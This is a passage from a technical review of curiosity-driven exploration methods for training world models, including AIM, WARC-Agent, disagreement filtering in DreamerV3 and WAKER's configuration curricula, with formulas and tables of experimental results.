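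Retraining also meant the ten tasks were no longer held out. The experiment shows that a model can adapt to an unfamiliar environment with little data, but it doesn't show that curiosity helps the model predict environments it has never visited.

### Action Influence Maximization

Bateman and colleagues designed Action Influence Maximization (AIM) to collect the alternative actions that expert demonstrations lack. Its full reward is

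r = log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s).

The first two terms are the action information. The other two reward states that matter for later use, with density ρ, but are rare in the data, with density d. Since the later use is usually unknown, Bateman and colleagues treat all states as equally important, which makes ρ a constant and leaves −log d(s) as a novelty term. Each round has four steps:

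1. Fit models of q, β and d to the recorded transitions.
2. Score every recorded transition, after rescaling action information and novelty so that neither dominates.
3. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that lead to high scores.
4. Run this policy for 100 episodes and add them to the data.

After the last round, a new world model trains on the whole dataset.

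The imitation in step 3 keeps the agent near the existing data, so that the explored region grows outwards instead of forming islands. The theory behind it considers one state at a time and says that the best new policy is

π*(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) exp(E[r]),

with r in natural logarithms. In the corridor, the weight for left is 0.02 × 1/0.02 = 1 and the weight for right is 0.98 × 1/0.98 = 1. The new policy therefore chooses each action half the time, and the information per step rises from 0.14 bits to 1 bit in a single round.

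Under the same formula, AIM in its ideal form amplifies rare actions but can't discover missing ones. If the recordings never contain a right turn at a junction, β is zero for that action, and so is π*. In practice, the neural network that chooses actions may still produce some new ones. Bateman and colleagues also point out that their guarantee does not extend to the sequences of decisions an agent makes in a real task.

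AIM was tested on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The score was how much of the tip of the robot's arm the model drew correctly over ten steps, which shows whether the predicted arm follows the given actions. The test trajectories came from a weak imitator of the expert. A model trained on 3,000 expert demonstrations and 500 AIM episodes matched one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. Adding data from random actions or from several other curiosity methods did not consistently improve the score.

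A second test used 33-step rollouts, sharper images and a second policy, which pushes the block away from the target. The table gives the percentage of the arm tip and of the block that each model drew correctly:

| Training episodes | Imitator: arm | Imitator: block | Pushing away: arm | Pushing away: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 26.7 | 32.2 | 29.7 | 19.0 |
| 300,000 expert | 27.5 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
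| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 48.5 | 40.3 | 37.5 | 20.1 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 prediction-error curiosity | 22.2 | 39.3 | 26.7 | 24.2 |
| 3,000 recovery | 31.5 | 42.2 | 39.6 | 27.6 |

AIM's large advantage is in predicting the arm. For the block, prediction-error curiosity did almost as well on the imitator's trajectories and better when the policy pushed the block away. This difference between arm and block may partly reflect the experimental setup, because Bateman and colleagues based the prediction-error reward only on the block's position but used the arm as their main measure. Still, arm accuracy dropped after they added curiosity data, which is consistent with distant data sometimes being unhelpful.

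The recovery data comes from a much simpler method, which alternates between an expert and random movement and uses no curiosity reward. It outperformed the mixture of expert and AIM data on everything except predicting the arm in the imitator's trajectories. Adding the AIM episodes to the recovery data raised the arm score on those trajectories from 31.5% to 51.1% but did not improve block predictions. AIM therefore seems most useful for learning precise control close to the demonstrated behaviour.

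Bateman and colleagues also tested the parts of the reward separately, scoring each step by the lower of the arm and block accuracies. When the policy pushed the block away, the novelty term alone scored 16% higher than the full reward (19.2% against 16.5%). That policy visits states far from the demonstrations, where covering more states matters most. On the imitator's trajectories, novelty alone matched the full reward, and keeping the first round's reward without refitting it scored 10% higher than the full reward. The experiments support collecting more varied data near the demonstrations, but give little reason to prefer this exact reward. Bateman and colleagues trained one model per dataset, and all the Push-T tests vary the policy rather than the configuration.

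### Exploring unfamiliar games

A world model can also guide exploration by predicting what the agent will see, without estimating its own errors. Onoda and colleagues' WARC-Agent combines WARC with a program that maps the game states it has visited and the actions it has tried in each. On its own, this program picks an untried action at random. WARC-Agent instead uses WARC to predict the frame after each untried action, extends the most unusual predictions by another step, and chooses the action whose predicted frame differs most from those already seen. In one game, the original program kept clicking tiles that did nothing, while WARC-Agent clicked the ones that responded.

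They ran each version ten times on 20 games, with 1,000 actions per run. The efficiency score, relative to human players, runs from 0 to 100:

| Explorer | Runs that cleared the first level | Runs that cleared the second level | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a world model | 30% | 7% | 0.17 |
| With WARC frozen | 32% | 5.5% | 0.21 |
| With WARC learning during play | 46% | 10.5% | 0.52 |
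| With the true simulator | 61% | 30% | 1.44 |

WARC tripled the explorer's efficiency, and most of the gain required learning during play. Using the true simulator nearly tripled the score again, so better predictions would help further. But even with perfect predictions, the explorer cleared no level in four of the games, because it searches for new frames and has no information about the goal. All these scores are far below those of the coding agents that complete the same games.

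WARC trained on each game as it played, so the second level, which has a new layout, is closer to a test on a held-out configuration. Among runs that cleared the first level, about 23% also cleared the second, whether they used WARC or no world model, compared with 49% when they used the true simulator. WARC's advantage appears mainly in the first layout, although runs that finish the first level late have fewer actions left for the second.

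Savov, Kazemi and colleagues, in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, instead reward an agent for the model's uncertainty about the next image. Their model divides the image into tokens and predicts a probability for each possible value of each token. The reward is the average entropy of the most uncertain quarter of the tokens, which leaves out the still background. Like prediction error, this reward can attract an agent to noise, because even a perfect model's prediction for a pixel with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit.

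In three platform games, the reward led agents to move forward and get past obstacles. Savov and colleagues retrained the model on data from these agents or from random actions, then tested it on trajectories from agents that had learned to play well. Exploration data gave better image quality in all three games, for example 30.6 against 27.0 decibels in *Adventure Island II*. The benefit for control, measured by how much image quality fell when a random action replaced the correct one, was uneven. In *Smurfs*, the drop was 1.55 decibels after training on exploration data and 0.65 after training on random data, but in *Super Mario Bros.* the drops were nearly equal (0.57 and 0.54). Some of the improvement in image quality may come simply from exploration data including scenes that skilled players reach but random players rarely see.

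### Limiting exploration to where the model is reliable

An agent that learns from model rollouts has to visit places where the model is unreliable, but a policy trained on rollouts from those places may learn from impossible events. Liu and colleagues add a disagreement signal to the task reward in DreamerV3 to encourage exploration, and use the same signal to discard rollouts with too much disagreement before the policy trains.

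Disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so a single threshold would reject many useful rollouts near their end. Liu and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the disagreement at each step. They flag a step if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above that step's mean, and discard the rollout if at least a quarter of its steps (four in a 16-step rollout) are flagged.

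In a simulated motorway task, the agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for ordinary DreamerV3. Exploration and filtering each helped on its own, and the combination worked best. But the agent's crashes were more severe than DreamerV3's (3,064 against 2,449 on the study's scale), so the longer distance does not mean safer driving. For the robot-control and Atari tests, Liu and colleagues chose tasks where DreamerV3 was known to be weak, which makes a large average improvement easier to get.

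They did not test separately on held-out configurations. One of their environments generates new mazes, but the agents train and are scored on mazes from the same generator. The filter could also fail in a new configuration because it compares each rollout with recent ones. It detects a few unusual rollouts among many ordinary ones, but if all rollouts become unreliable at once, the running mean rises with them and the filter gradually stops rejecting them.

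### Choosing which configurations to explore

An agent needs to explore more than one maze to learn what makes a wall block movement, even if it explores the first one thoroughly. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* introduces WAKER, which chooses the next training configuration by favoring those where the model is less reliable.

For each configuration it has visited, WAKER imagines rollouts of an exploration policy and averages the ensemble's disagreement along them. In 20% of episodes, it picks a configuration at random. Otherwise, it picks configuration c with probability

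P(c) ∝ exp(e_c / η),

where e_c is the rescaled disagreement and η controls how strongly WAKER favours high values. If three mazes have values of 0, 1 and 2 and η is 1, WAKER visits them in about 14%, 26% and 60% of episodes. The random choices keep it from permanently neglecting a maze in which the models wrongly agree.

Another version of WAKER ranks configurations by how fast disagreement on them is falling. In principle, this keeps it from repeatedly choosing a maze that will always be unpredictable. In the experiments, choosing the configurations with the highest disagreement generally worked better.

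The tests used configurations outside the training range, such as a room with one more block than any in training, or steeper terrain. The exploration phase had no task reward. Policies for specific tasks then trained entirely inside the world model. The table gives their average scores, as a share of success for the blocks and as a return for the terrain:

| Held-out configuration | Random exploration, random configurations | Plan2Explore, random configurations | Plan2Explore, WAKER's configurations |
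|---|---|---|---|
| Extra block, simple robot | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Extra block, car | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Steeper terrain, walking robot | 401 | 603 | 660 |
| Steeper terrain, hopping robot | 20 | 260 | 322 |

This is the clearest evidence that targeted exploration helps in held-out configurations. The first two columns differ only in how the agent explores, and the last two only in how it chooses where to explore. Both changes improved the results in all four tests, although on stairs the hopping robot gained nothing from WAKER's choices. The scores within the training range also improved, so the results don't show that the generalisation gap became smaller. The study measured prediction errors only within that range, where WAKER reduced the worst ones.

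Variety still mattered, as training only in the most complex configuration gave poor results across the training range. On the car's block-sorting task, this approach averaged 4% success in the worst tenth of test configurations, compared with 67% for training in random configurations and 89% for WAKER.

A world model with built-in object structure can apply what it learned from exploration to scenes with a different number of objects. In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius let an agent play with four objects and rewarded it when its world models disagreed. Each model applied the same network to every object and every pair of objects. Using these models without retraining, a planner moved 93% of objects to a target in scenes with three or five objects, about the same as with four (91%). An ordinary network did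 equally well with four objects after enough play, but its fixed input size prevented it from handling a different number.

Structure also affected what the agent explored. The object-based models' predictions soon differed mainly about what happens near objects, while the ordinary models' predictions also differed strongly near the walls, and those models took over four times as long to direct the agent towards objects. But Sancaktar and colleagues gave the models each object's position and speed directly, and they did not compare curiosity data with random data in the scenes with three or five objects. Their result therefore shows that a structured model can generalise from curiosity data, but it does not show how much curiosity contributed.

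Choosing configurations works only if the available set contains the variation that matters. In the example of the light and the gate, WAKER can't select a maze with a taped switch if nobody has built one.
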